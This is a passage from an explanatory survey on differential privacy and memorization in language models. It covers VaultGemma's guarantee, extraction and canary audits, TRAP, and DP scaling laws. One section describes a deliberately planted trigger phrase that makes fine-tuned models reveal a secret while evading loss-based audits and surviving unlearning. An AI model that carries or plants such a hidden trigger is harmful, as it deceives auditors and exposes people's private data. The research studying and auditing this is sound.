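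It follows that DP controls extraction only when a secret is hard enough to guess. Che and colleagues state the requirement in bits of min-entropy: a secret has $H$ bits if its likeliest value has probability $2^{-H}$. To keep an attacker with $m$ guesses below a success rate τ (of at most one half), when δ is zero, it is enough that

$$H \ge \varepsilon \log_2 e + \log_2(m/\tau).$$

With ε = 4, one guess and a tolerated risk of 10%, the secret needs at least 9.09 bits, so its most likely value can have a probability of at most about 1 in 546. A random four-digit code meets this requirement with 13.3 bits. A birthday without the year has about 8.5 bits and falls short, as does any yes/no diagnosis.

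The threshold also affects how researchers should interpret tests with canaries, or planted secrets. Che and colleagues released counts of canaries with noise that satisfied ε = 1, and gave an attacker four guesses. The attacker recovered an easily guessed secret 41% of the time, which is within the DP ceiling of 76%. Guessing the four likeliest values without seeing the counts would have succeeded 35.5% of the time. Under the same noise, the attacker recovered a random 10-bit secret 1% of the time.

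They found the same pattern with canaries for Pythia-410m, a language model they fine-tuned with DP at ε = 4. Guessing without access to the fine-tuned model reproduced 32.1% of the canaries below the 9.09-bit threshold and none of the 39 above it. A model that reproduces a canary below the threshold has therefore not necessarily memorized it.

### Repetition and VaultGemma's guarantee

The key-box code appeared in one note. If several records contain a secret, the upper bound on an attacker's chance of learning it rises quickly, and Google's VaultGemma shows how much this can matter.

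VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per 1,024-token sequence. If a secret appears in one sequence and an attacker would otherwise have a one in ten million chance of guessing it, the attacker's chance stays below one in a million even after the model trains on that sequence. Google trained the model for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each, so it went through its 13 trillion tokens roughly four times, and the calculation of ε includes every pass.

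The VaultGemma team built the training mixture by sampling documents from many sources, with more weight on the better ones, and could draw the same document up to seven times. For most sources the number was below three. In its technical report, the team counts each copy as a separate privacy unit, so the published ε covers one copy at a time.

To find out what the guarantee implies for all seven copies, one can apply the definition of DP seven times, removing one copy at each step. Each step multiplies the probability of a result by at most $e^{2}$, so the whole chain multiplies it by at most $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. The δ from each step also grows as it passes through the remaining steps, and the total is

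$$\delta\,(1 + e^{2} + e^{4} + \dots + e^{12}) \approx 2.1 \times 10^{-5}.$$

A common shortcut replaces each of the seven terms with the largest one, which gives δ = 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. With either δ, the group's ε is 14, and the ceiling for the one-in-ten-million secret is 1.2 million × 0.0000001, or about 12%.

| Copies of the record | ε for the group | Ceiling for a one-in-ten-million secret | Ceiling for a random four-digit code |
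|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.00007% | 0.07% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0005% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.004% | 4% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.2% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 14 | 12% | over 99.9% |

A secret can also repeat within one document. A ten-page letter with the patient's reference number at the top of each page may fill several sequences, and each counts as another copy.

### Why the 12% is not a leak rate

The 12% is the upper limit under the published guarantee for a document drawn seven times. Nobody has measured leakage close to that, and Google's memorization test on VaultGemma, covered in the next section, detected none.

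One reason for the gap is that the proof covers an attacker who knows every training record except the secret one. The usual calculation of ε for DP-SGD also assumes that this attacker sees the model after every training step. A clinic that sends prompts to a hospital's finished model has far less information.

The conversion for groups is also loose. Ganesh (2024), in *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling*, points out that it works for any DP process because it ignores how the process operates. He instead calculates a group's guarantee directly from the training settings, accounting for how many of the copies are likely to fall into the same batch. For 2,000 steps with noise multiplier σ = 1, a 1% chance of drawing each example and δ = 10⁻⁶, a Google software library using the older approach reported an infinite ε, meaning no guarantee, for groups of nine or more.

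A simpler case shows roughly how much the conversion can overstate the risk. Suppose someone releases a single result with just enough Gaussian noise to satisfy VaultGemma's ε and δ. For a secret repeated in seven records, Che and colleagues' formula for Gaussian noise gives a ceiling of about 0.2%, compared with 12% from the conversion. VaultGemma's training involved many steps on random batches, so its true ceiling will differ. The technical report lists the noise multiplier, batch size and number of steps, the main inputs to Ganesh's method.

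Che and colleagues also compared the theoretical limits with results from real training. They fine-tuned Pythia-410m with ε between 0.05 and 16 and planted canaries up to eight times each. To measure memorization, they scored the model's predictions of a canary from 0 to 1 and subtracted the score it would get without training on that canary. In all 28 combinations of ε and number of copies, the difference was 0.006 or less, and they extracted no canaries. Without DP, the difference rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight. The theoretical limit was low enough for the experiment to test in only eight of the 28 combinations, and none of those eight exceeded it.

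These results support the common practice of using an ε whose formal guarantee looks weak, but they do not prove that the practice is safe. A hospital that relies on the gap between the ceiling and the measured rate is again relying on evidence from the attacks researchers have tried so far.

### Memorization and extraction can come apart

Auditors often use loss-based audits, which measure how well a model predicts a record's own text. A high score suggests memorization. Che and colleagues prove that neither memorization, measured this way, nor extractability limits the other, so a low score does not show that a record is safe from extraction, although many people assume it does.

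In Che and colleagues' first construction, the model has memorized a secret that an attacker can't reliably extract. At each of four positions, it divides its probability evenly among the true token and three decoys. It gives the true token far more probability than a model without the record would, so a loss-based audit detects the record easily. But the secret has 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 equally likely versions, so an attacker with 16 guesses finds the right one about 6% of the time. When they built this pattern into Pythia-410m, a loss-based test separated the secret from unseen text perfectly, and a list of 16 guesses contained the secret in one of 16 trials.

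The second construction reverses the situation. Che and colleagues fine-tuned two models of about 1.5 billion parameters on documents in which an unusual trigger phrase came just before a secret, but left out the record the secret belonged to. The models produced the secret at least 98% of the time when given the trigger, but essentially never when given the text that precedes the secret in its own record. The best of five common audits detected between 8% and 23% of secrets of one or two tokens while wrongly flagging 5% of other records. The detection rate exceeded 90% only for secrets of 16 tokens.

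The trigger also worked after attempts to delete a secret from a trained model. Che and colleagues ran two methods for making a model forget specific text until it passed a standard check. The trigger still retrieved the secret every time in three of four tests, and 81% of the time in the fourth.

Both constructions are deliberate. Only someone who controls the training run can plant the trigger, and Che and colleagues leave open whether ordinary training ever produces the decoy pattern. A hospital that trains its own model has less reason to worry about a hidden trigger than one that hires a contractor or buys a fine-tuned model. But in either case, a loss-based audit that finds no leak is weak evidence, because it tests only one way of prompting the model.

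The guessing bound still holds for trigger phrases, because its derivation makes no assumption about what the attacker types. But each training record that contains the trigger and the secret counts as another copy of the secret.

### Secrets that span many people's records

Group privacy describes what happens when a secret appears in $k$ records, but in ordinary language $k$ may be unknown. In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) give the example of Alice, who texts her friend Bob about her divorce. Bob then mentions it to Charlie. If the privacy unit is everything that one user wrote, the guarantee covers the removal of all Alice's messages, but Bob's messages would still reveal the divorce. Brown, Lee and colleagues also found an email from an employee of the energy company Enron that contained his wife's social security number.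 She had written none of the company's email, so a guarantee for each author would not have covered her.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the formal guarantee remains true in these cases, but they object that it protects a unit of data, while people expect it to protect a piece of information about them. The guarantee also weakens as more people share a secret, even though the secret may be no less sensitive. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of confidential financial documents, for over a year before publication, and their sources' identities remained just as sensitive throughout.

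Clinical notes have the same problem, because doctors record family histories. A woman's bipolar disorder may appear in her own notes, her daughter's and her husband's. Even if the hospital makes the patient the privacy unit, her diagnosis spans three units, so a guarantee of ε = 2 for each patient weakens to ε = 6 for the diagnosis. For a diagnosis with even odds, the ceiling rises from 93% to 99.9%.

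Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text intended for the public, except for personal models that stay with the user whose data they learn from. That would rule out the hospital's model. A less drastic response is to enlarge the privacy unit. *It's My Data Too* (Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues, 2025) proposes attributing each training example to everyone involved in it. In the paper's example, Alice emails Bob to wish him a good recovery from surgery. If emails were attributed only to their senders, this one would not count as Bob's. The paper's guarantee covers every email he sent or received, so the model would come out nearly the same even if all of those emails had contained different text.

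The trainer selects a subset of the emails in which nobody appears more than a fixed number of times, then adds enough noise to protect a group of that many emails. Finding the largest such subset is computationally intractable in general, so Ganesh and colleagues use a simple procedure that goes through the emails and keeps those that fit within the limit. This discards some of the data and favours emails with few participants. The guarantee covers the contents of the emails but not who wrote to whom.

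A hospital could adapt the idea by attributing each note to the patient and to every relative it names. The woman's disorder would then count as hers in all three sets of notes. This fixes much of the mismatch, but only where someone can list the people concerned. Email headers list senders and recipients, but a note may mention "her mother" without naming her. Brown and colleagues had already considered a unit that includes whole conversations, and pointed out that Alice's unit would still leave out an exchange between Bob and Charlie because she takes no part in it.

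The remaining option is to make each secret the unit of protection. *Hush! Protecting Secrets During Model Training* (Ganesh, McMahan and colleagues, 2025) does this for companies that train on their own documents, such as a trading firm whose code contains confidential strategies. The company lists its secrets and sets a ceiling on the chance that an attacker could reconstruct each one. An algorithm then decides how often to use each document, so that the most sensitive secrets appear least often in training. In the paper's experiments, this method needed about an eighth as much noise as DP-SGD on the full dataset, and the model's error on new text was about 7.5% lower.

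The method does not hide that a secret exists or which documents contain it. Its designers contrast their setting with a hospital's, where the patients are not the ones training the model and strong protection is usually an ethical or legal requirement. The method also depends on someone finding every document that contains each secret, which its designers describe as perhaps the hardest part and leave as an open problem. In Brown and colleagues' example, Bob replies to Alice with a question about custody of her children, and software would have to recognise that his question is also about Alice's divorce.

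## Memorization tests on language models trained with differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) sets a formal upper limit on how much a model can leak. To measure how much a particular model does leak, researchers run extraction and membership tests, much as they do on models trained without DP. Two teams have tested Google's VaultGemma this way, and their results appear to conflict. Google's team found no memorized text, while researchers at the University of Illinois got the model to reproduce 7.6% of the passages they tried.

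### Two tests of VaultGemma

Sinha and McKenna report that Google's team drew about a million passages from the training data, spread evenly across its sources. They gave each model 50 tokens of a passage and compared the next 50 tokens it produced with the original. A passage counted as exactly memorized if all 50 matched, and as approximately memorized if changing at most 10% of the tokens would make them match. VaultGemma had memorized none in either sense, while every Gemma model trained without DP had memorized some. The newer Gemmas memorized less than the older ones, which the team attributes to changes in architecture and training. VaultGemma follows the older Gemma 2 recipe, so those changes cannot explain why it had memorized none.

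In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi looked for passages that a model was more likely to have memorized. They started from a public benchmark of 15,000 passages from the Pile, each 100 tokens long. Every passage occurs at least five times in the Pile, its first half has only one continuation there, and its second half is not just a short repeated string. Converting the text to VaultGemma's tokens left 14,460 usable passages.

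| Model | Exact match, one try | Within 10% of the tokens, one try | Exact match, best of five tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B (trained with DP) | 7.6% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 18.2% | not reported |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.9% | 17.1% | 13.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 13.6% | 21.2% | not reported |

The 7.6% amounts to about 1,100 passages. When the researchers asked for the next 75 tokens instead of 50, VaultGemma still reproduced 4.3% of the passages exactly, compared with 7.8% for Gemma 2 2B. Extra tries helped an attacker about as much against VaultGemma as against Gemma 2 2B.

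### Why both results fit the guarantee

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Most passages in a random sample of web text occur only once, so the guarantee applies to them in full. If a model that never trained on a passage would almost never produce the passage's next 50 tokens, then VaultGemma, with ε = 2, can produce them at most 7.4 times as often, which is still almost never.

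For a passage in five sequences, group privacy weakens the guarantee to ε = 10, which allows a 22,000-fold increase. The actual number of copies could be much larger, because VaultGemma was trained on 13 trillion tokens, many times the size of the Pile. In one of the Illinois examples, VaultGemma received the first half of a cryptographic hash, a long string of random-looking characters, and completed it correctly. Nobody could guess the second half from the first, so the model almost certainly learned it in training. The hash is part of a line of code that web developers copy from site to site to load a popular software library, and DP training does not stop a model from learning text that many records share.

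The two results are also compatible given the sample sizes. If VaultGemma had memorized three in every million sequences, a random sample of a million would still miss all of them about 5% of the time. Its training data contains roughly 12.7 billion sequences, so about 38,000 would be memorized at that rate. Google's test found none, which shows that memorization is very rare among typical passages but gives little information about the most repeated ones.

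### Limits of the Illinois test

Google has not published VaultGemma's training data. Diwan and colleagues know how often each passage occurs in the Pile, but not whether or how often it occurs in Google's data.

Language models can also complete text they have never seen if it is predictable enough. Diwan and colleagues raise this objection to Google's test, but it also applies to their own, which did not include a model known not to have trained on the passages. In Carlini and colleagues' 2022 control, GPT-2 completed about 6% of Pile passages without having trained on the Pile. The samples differed, so this rate is not directly comparable to the Illinois rate of 7.6%. But the two are close enough that predictable text could account for much of the Illinois result, though the hash shows that it does not account for all of it.

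VaultGemma's rate is about 30% below those of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but for the same reason, this gap does not measure how much memorization DP prevents. VaultGemma is less capable than ordinary models of its size and would complete fewer predictable passages even if it had memorized as many passages. Gemma 2 2B also has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma.

The Illinois researchers also tried to obtain personal data by sending VaultGemma 200 prompts such as "Email address of Alice is" and searching the web for the answers. Two answers matched real people. One contained the full name, employer and website of a council employee in London. The researchers confirmed that the email address in that answer existed, but could confirm only the country code of the phone number.

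Diwan and colleagues state that the two matches are "not calibrated evidence of memorization". A common first name combined with a common surname and a large employer may describe a real person by chance. The test also had only 60 different prompts, made from six templates and ten first names. The researchers always took the model's most probable answer, so repeating a prompt would normally produce the same answer.

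### How canary audits estimate leakage

Neither test estimates ε. Researchers do that with a canary audit, which compares models trained with and without a planted record. *VaultGemma receipt completion under the pre-registration proposal*, a post on a personal website, classes Google's result as evidence about leakage rather than a formal audit, and says there has been little outside auditing of such models.

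In the simplest audit, the auditors train a model many times, adding the canary to half of the runs. An attack then examines each model and guesses whether the canary was in its training data. Let TPR be the share of runs with the canary in which the attack correctly reports it, and FPR the share of runs without it in which the attack raises a false alarm. The definition of DP requires

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\mathrm{TPR}-\delta}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

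An attack that succeeds often and rarely raises false alarms therefore puts a lower bound on ε. *Canaries in the Bank* (2026) also applies a second formula to the attack's correct and incorrect reports that the canary is absent, then takes the larger of the two results. To allow for chance, it replaces each measured rate with the most cautious value that the data support.

Suppose the auditors train 100 models with the canary and 100 without, and the attack detects the canary in 60 of the first group and raises no false alarms in the second. With 95% confidence for each rate, the true detection rate could be as low as 51% and the true false-alarm rate as high as 3%. This puts ε at no less than ln(0.51/0.03), or about 2.8. With only 200 models, even a perfect attack could not establish a lower bound above about 3.5.

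Training a large language model 200 times is too expensive, so newer audits plant many independent canaries in a single run and guess separately whether each one was included. *Let's Ask Gauss* (2026) refines this approach by keeping a numerical score for each canary, where earlier versions kept only a yes or no, and by using the fact that these scores approximately follow a bell curve.

The estimated ε depends heavily on the canaries. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* compares two canary designs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model trained without DP. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack detected 4.2% of the older canaries and 49.6% of the new ones. With δ and sampling error ignored, the formula gives an ε of at least 1.4 for the older canaries and at least 3.9 for the new ones. An auditor who used only the older canaries might have taken 1.4 as a sign of good protection, although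 the model had no privacy guarantee.

*Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) also reports estimates of privacy leakage several times higher when the canaries were adjusted to be easier to detect. The gains were less consistent at ε = 1, where the added noise hides most of the signal.

Even good audits usually demonstrate an ε well below the stated one. According to *UniAud* (2025), the best earlier audits of models trained at ε = 4 demonstrated only about 1.3 when the auditor saw just the model's outputs, and about 2.2 when the auditor could look inside the training process. The privacy proof may overstate the real leakage, or the attacks may be too weak to find it, and an audit cannot show which.

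Audits are much better at catching mistakes. If a company states ε = 1 and an audit shows that ε is at least 3, then the code or the privacy calculation is wrong. This could happen if, for instance, a programmer clipped the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient.

### Models with the same ε can leak very differently

Even a correct ε does not determine how much a model reveals. In *Empirical Privacy Variance*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models on Enron emails and Llama 2 models on invented author profiles. For each ε from 1 to 16, they varied the batch size, number of training steps and learning rate, and set the noise so that every combination had the same guarantee. They tried up to 60 combinations per setting and kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement on the task.

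In one test, the Llama models had to name the genre each invented author writes in. At ε = 8, some versions of the 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly for more than 80% of the authors, while others were right for very few. Changing only the random numbers affected the results much less than changing the settings did.

The learning rate is not used to calculate ε, although it controls how far the model moves in response to each noisy gradient. In the two settings that Hu and colleagues analysed statistically, larger batches, more steps and higher learning rates were all associated with more memorization. Developers often tune these hyperparameters to make a private model more accurate, which the paper shows tends to increase leakage at a fixed ε.

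An 80% success rate does not violate the guarantee. The researchers in that experiment had expanded the dataset fourfold by paraphrasing, so each fact appeared in several training samples, while ε covered only one sample. A genre is also much easier to guess than a phone number.

The gap between models still matters for setting a standard. Suppose a regulator tests one model at ε = 8, finds little leakage, and approves every model with an ε of 8 or less. Another developer's model could meet that standard but leak far more because it was trained with a higher learning rate. Hu and colleagues conclude that ε alone cannot certify a model trained with DP-SGD, and that a regulator would have to test many training configurations before choosing a threshold. Following common practice, their ε values also exclude the privacy lost by trying many settings on the private data, so the true guarantees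 are somewhat weaker than stated.

### Repeated secrets in fine-tuning data

A hospital that fine-tunes an existing model needs to know how many times a secret must appear in its data before an attacker can extract it. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured this in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* by planting 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each between 1 and 50 times, among 75,000 ordinary examples. The attacker knew the text that came before each secret and succeeded if the secret appeared anywhere in the model's answer.

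Each model was trained in three ways: normally, with gradient clipping but no noise, and with full DP-SGD at ε = 5. The table shows how many copies of each secret were needed before the attacker could extract at least half of the secrets.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping only | DP-SGD, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | not reached |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | not reached |
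| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | not reached |
| VaultGemma 1B | not reached | not reached | not reached |

With DP-SGD, the attacker extracted no secrets, even those planted 50 times. The formal guarantee is too weak to ensure this, since group privacy turns ε = 5 for one copy into ε = 250 for 50 copies. The evidence therefore covers only the attacks Noor and colleagues tried, on models trained for three passes over the data at a low learning rate. Clipping without noise delayed extraction in two of the models but did not prevent it.

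VaultGemma memorized less than the other models even under ordinary fine-tuning. Its privacy guarantee covers only the data Google trained it on, so the guarantee cannot directly explain this result. VaultGemma may learn new text more slowly, but the experiment does not test this.

### What drives memorization in fine-tuning

Noor and colleagues chose their training settings in advance and varied only the number of copies and the protection. In *TRAP*, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how the settings affect memorization of sensitive details, then proposed an alternative to DP.

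The researchers used three kinds of data: student essays with names, email addresses and phone numbers replaced by realistic substitutes; invented job applications; and published medical cases, each with an invented patient identifier added. To test whether a model had memorized a patient's diagnosis, they deleted the case description and gave the model only the identifier, so a correct answer could come only from memory.

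To measure memorization, they split each dataset in half, trained one model on each half, and compared the probabilities the two models gave to the same token. Both models learn that doctors often prescribe aspirin after a heart attack, so both give that word a high probability. Only the model that trained on a particular patient's record has any reason to favour that patient's phone number. The difference for token $x_t$ is

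$$a_t = \log p(x_t) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t),$$

where $p$ comes from the model under test and $p_{\text{ref}}$ from the reference model, which trained on the other half. If the first gives the next digit of a phone number a probability of 0.5 and the second gives it 0.1, $a_t$ is ln 5, or about 1.6.

Training for too long greatly increased memorization. Developers usually check a model on held-out text after each pass over the data and keep the version with the lowest error, a practice called early stopping. In 35 pairs of runs on the job applications, models trained with early stopping gave the secret 2.6 times the probability they gave comparable unseen values, while models that continued training gave it 111.6 times the probability. An attack based on these probabilities had an AUC of 0.73 with early stopping and 0.88 without. Across the three datasets, memorization typically kept growing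 until training had lasted about ten times as long as it should have, and then levelled off.

Early stopping is less effective at preventing memorization of details that can't be predicted from the rest of the text. A model trained on essays gets better at writing them over several passes through the data, but it also learns the email addresses they contain. Training continues because the error on held-out text keeps falling. Memorization in the essays rose from the first pass onwards.

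Memorization affects rare cases most. The researchers mixed a few examples containing a random "favourite number" into 2,000 ordinary job applications, where they made up 1% of the data. When trained on the rare examples alone, the model reached its lowest held-out error after one pass. When trained on the mixture, it kept improving for about ten passes and memorized the numbers far more strongly. A hospital would face the same problem with the few patients who have a rare disease, because the error on thousands of routine notes would determine when training stops.

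Three other factors mattered:

- Smaller datasets led to more memorization, because each record made up a larger share of the training.
- Higher learning rates led to more memorization in 14 of 15 series of experiments. On the medical cases, this held even between models that fitted their training data equally well.
- Models memorized answers that they could not work out. When an applicant's portal number followed a simple rule, the model learned the rule and had little need to store individual numbers. When the rule was too hard, it stored them.

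In the fine-tuning experiments, model size had no consistent effect on memorization when the researchers used early stopping. When training ran too long, larger models memorized more, as did larger models of the same family in the extraction studies on models trained from scratch.

### TRAP compared with differential privacy

No combination of these settings brought memorization down to chance, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues added a penalty to the training process. TRAP first trains a reference model on half of the data. It then trains the final model on the other half, minimising the average over all tokens of

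$$-\log p(x_t) + \lambda \max(0,\ a_t - c).$$

The first term is the usual error. The second applies only when the final model's advantage over the reference exceeds a threshold $c$, which the researchers usually set to zero. When it applies, the model learns that token at half strength if the weight λ is 0.5 and stops learning it if λ is 1. If λ is 2, each step pushes the token's probability back down. Nobody has to label the sensitive details in advance, because the comparison with the reference identifies them.

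The researchers compared TRAP with DP training, LoRA and about a dozen methods for reducing overfitting. LoRA trains only a small set of added weights, which limits how much the model can store. The table shows results for a one-billion-parameter Pythia model fine-tuned on 20 of the medical cases. The AUC is for the strongest of four attack scores, converted from the rescaled value in the paper. The second column is the approximate probability the model assigned to each correct token of the diagnosis in new cases, calculated from the model's reported error.

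| Method | Probability per correct token, new cases | Attack AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clipping only | 10% | 0.94 |
| TRAP, λ = 2 | 7% | 0.69 |
| TRAP, λ = 4 | 5% | 0.62 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 4% | 0.62 |
| DP, ε = 16 | 2% | 0.59 |
| DP, ε = 8 | 1% | 0.55 |

With only 20 training cases, an AUC of up to about 0.63 is consistent with guessing, so the test cannot show whether the last four rows differ in protection. They do differ in how much of the benefit of fine-tuning they lose. An unprotected model assigned about 10% probability to each correct token. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that DP reduced leakage to chance level only when it removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning.

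Twenty records is close to the worst case for DP, however. A larger dataset allows larger batches, which average away more of the noise. The essays give a fairer comparison, with 3,268 documents and a 70-million-parameter model. At an attack AUC of about 0.58, DP with ε = 8 improved on the model before fine-tuning by roughly 45% as much as TRAP did. LoRA alone did better than TRAP alone on this data, and combining the two did best.

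On the mixture with rare favourite numbers, DP did not give both low leakage and a useful model. The unprotected 160-million-parameter model memorized the numbers almost perfectly. At ε = 256, which is too weak to be a meaningful guarantee, DP raised the model's error by about 60%, and the attack still had an AUC of about 0.75. At ε = 64, leakage fell to near chance, but the error was four times that of the unprotected model. TRAP with λ = 2 had similar leakage, with an error about 25% higher than the unprotected model's.

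The paper also tested federated averaging with two participants, each holding half of the essays. At the same error, the jointly trained model memorized more than a LoRA model trained on all the essays in one place. Its attack AUC was about 0.69 to 0.74, compared with 0.58 for the LoRA model.

TRAP has no formal guarantee. If $a_t$ stays at or below zero for every token of a phone number, the final model is no more likely to produce that number than the reference model is. But the penalty discourages positive values without ruling them out, and developers can check for them only in the texts they examine. The researchers did not test an attacker who knows about TRAP and trains their own models to defeat it. At high settings of λ, the models sometimes became worse at predicting secrets from their training data than unseen ones, a difference an attacker could also use.

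TRAP also depends on splitting the data so that no secret appears in both halves. If one does, the reference learns it too, and the penalty does not apply. A hospital would have to put all of a patient's notes in the same half, but a relative's notes in the other half might still mention the diagnosis. DP also weakens in this situation, but the loss can be calculated using group privacy, whereas TRAP offers no such estimate. Because of the split, the final model also learns directly from only half of the data.

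### Code models

DP's drawbacks looked much smaller in an experiment on code-generating models. Catal, Rani and Gall (2025), in *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation*, fine-tuned six models with between 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters on 25 recent Python projects. They trained each model without DP and with DP at ε values of 0.1, 1 and 10. To test memorization, they gave each model the first 50 tokens of 3,000 training snippets, allowed five attempts to complete each snippet, and counted exact and near matches. They excluded snippets that the original model could already complete, which removes much of the predictable text that complicates the Illinois test.

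Even at ε = 10, memorization fell by about 70% for software licences and almost 100% for import statements (lines that load other software), but only about 20% for control flow (code that decides which steps a program takes). Lowering ε further made little difference. The figure for licences is rough because only about 21 of the snippets (0.7%) were licences.

Catal and colleagues found no significant loss with DP on HumanEval, a standard benchmark of 164 programming problems, or on 45 problems drawn from the training projects. The models' error in predicting new code from the same projects was slightly higher with DP.

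These results are weaker evidence than they first appear that differentially private training preserves a model's performance. With six models, the statistical test can find a significant loss only if all six get worse, so it could miss a moderate average loss. HumanEval also measures skills the models had before fine-tuning, so a model that learned almost nothing from the 25 projects because of the noise would still do well on it.

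The guarantee applies to individual snippets, so code repeated across a project has weaker protection. The researchers also set δ to 1 divided by the number of training samples, well above the usual recommendation. Under a pessimistic interpretation, this value allows about one exposed snippet per training run.

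## What differential privacy costs a language model

Differential privacy (DP) removed most of the benefit of fine-tuning in some experiments and caused no significant loss in others. Test design explains part of that difference. The rest depends on how much noise DP training adds relative to the signal in the data, which changes with the batch size, the number of weights trained and the size of the dataset.

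### Noise, model size and batch size

DP-SGD adds noise to every weight separately. Clipping limits each example's gradient to a length of $C$ however many weights the model has, but the total length of the noise grows with the square root of the number of weights. For noise multiplier σ, batch size $B$ and $M$ weights, the noise in the averaged gradient has a typical length of

$$\frac{\sigma C}{B}\sqrt{M}.$$

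Google trained VaultGemma with σ = 0.614, an average of 517,989 sequences per batch and about one billion weights. The noise on each weight was therefore about 0.0000012 times $C$. The total length of the noise vector was this figure multiplied by the square root of a billion, about 31,600, or roughly 4% of $C$.

With the same σ and a batch of 1,024, the total length of the noise would be about 19 times $C$. The average of the clipped gradients has length at most $C$, so each training step would move the weights in an almost random direction.

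The figure of 19 is somewhat too high, because training with a smaller batch draws each sequence less often and so needs a smaller σ for the same ε. But getting back to 4% would require cutting σ about 500-fold, to roughly 0.001, which is too small to preserve the privacy guarantee. Over 100,000 steps with batches of 1,024, a given sequence has about a 0.8% chance of entering at least one batch. With so little noise, an attacker who saw every step would detect the sequence if it did, so δ could be no smaller than about 0.008, compared with about 10⁻¹⁰ for VaultGemma.

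Even noise with a length of 4% of $C$ is not negligible, because gradients from different sequences point in different directions and partly cancel, making the true average shorter than $C$. Sinha and McKenna say that the privacy noise is much greater than the natural randomness from the choice of sequences in a batch. At VaultGemma's batch size, that randomness has a length of at most about 0.14% of $C$.

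Huge batches need a lot of hardware. Google used 2,048 of its TPU chips, each processing four sequences at a time, 64 times before every update. To save computation, the team also shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens. The finished model accepts no longer input than that, so a hospital could give it a short letter to summarise but not a patient's full file.

According to *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (2026), noise also builds up from one layer to the next and tends to destabilise learning in deeper networks. The paper gives rules for carrying training settings over to wider models and larger batches, but none for deeper models.

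### Scaling laws for private training

Developers plan large training runs with scaling laws, which are formulas or fitted curves that predict a model's error from its size and the computation and data used to train it. In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) worked out the equivalent for DP. They trained BERT models, which learn by filling in hidden words, with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 noise levels.

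Training every model at very large batch sizes would have cost too much, so the researchers kept the batch at 1,024 and varied the noise, assuming that batch size affects the error mainly through the ratio σ/$B$. They then used privacy-accounting software to calculate the ratio for any combination of ε, dataset size, batch size and number of steps, and read the expected error from the fitted curves.

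The trade-off comes from a simple formula for the computation that training needs. For sequences of $S$ tokens and $T$ training steps, it is approximately

$$6 \times M \times B \times S \times T$$

arithmetic operations. On a fixed budget, a model twice as large leaves room for only half as many sequences. Without DP, the recommended balance is about 20 training tokens per parameter. With ε between 1 and 10, McKenna and colleagues found that a good balance was typically between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, because extra sequences per batch dilute the noise while extra parameters add to it. With 10²² operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with about 10 billion for an ordinary one.

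VaultGemma fits this pattern. Its training run processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, or 53,000 per parameter, and took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations. Under the 20-token rule, the same computation would suit an ordinary model of about 50 billion parameters. To get the privacy guarantee, Google trained a model about one-fiftieth that size.

More computation helps only up to a point. With text from 100 million people and ε = 1, McKenna and colleagues found little improvement beyond 10²⁰ operations, where the best model had 114 million parameters. Larger batches sample each person's text more often, so the privacy accounting eventually requires noise to grow in proportion to batch size. The gains from larger batches fade roughly when the batch size approaches $N\sqrt{\varepsilon/T}$, where $N$ is the number of people or sequences protected.

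For VaultGemma that limit is about 57 million sequences, a hundred times the batch Google used, so Google could have reduced the noise further with more chips. For a hospital training on a million notes for 10,000 steps at ε = 2, the limit is only about 14,000 notes. Under the settings in the earlier DP-SGD example (σ = 4, batches of 1% of the notes, ε = 1.26), the noise in a one-billion-parameter model would be about 13 times $C$. To reduce it much further, the hospital would need many more notes, which it cannot buy.

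Weakening the guarantee does not solve the problem either. At ε = 1,000, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best training settings were still closer to those for ε = 1 than to those for ordinary training. McKenna and colleagues estimate that a private one-billion-parameter model would ideally be trained on text from a billion people, using 10²³ operations and an ε of about 10.

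These laws came from small BERT models, but the method also worked for Gemma. Google refitted the curves for the Gemma design before training VaultGemma, and the predicted error was within 1% of the final error. Good planning also saves computation. In one comparison, a well-chosen configuration needed a fifth as much to match the best of three conventional ones.

### VaultGemma's benchmark scores

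Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 from 2019. VaultGemma's scores are in Google's model card, *vaultgemma 1b*, and the technical report adds scores for the other two models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each model and the percentage expected from guessing, based on the number of answer options.

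| Benchmark | Guessing | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC Easy (easier school science) | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
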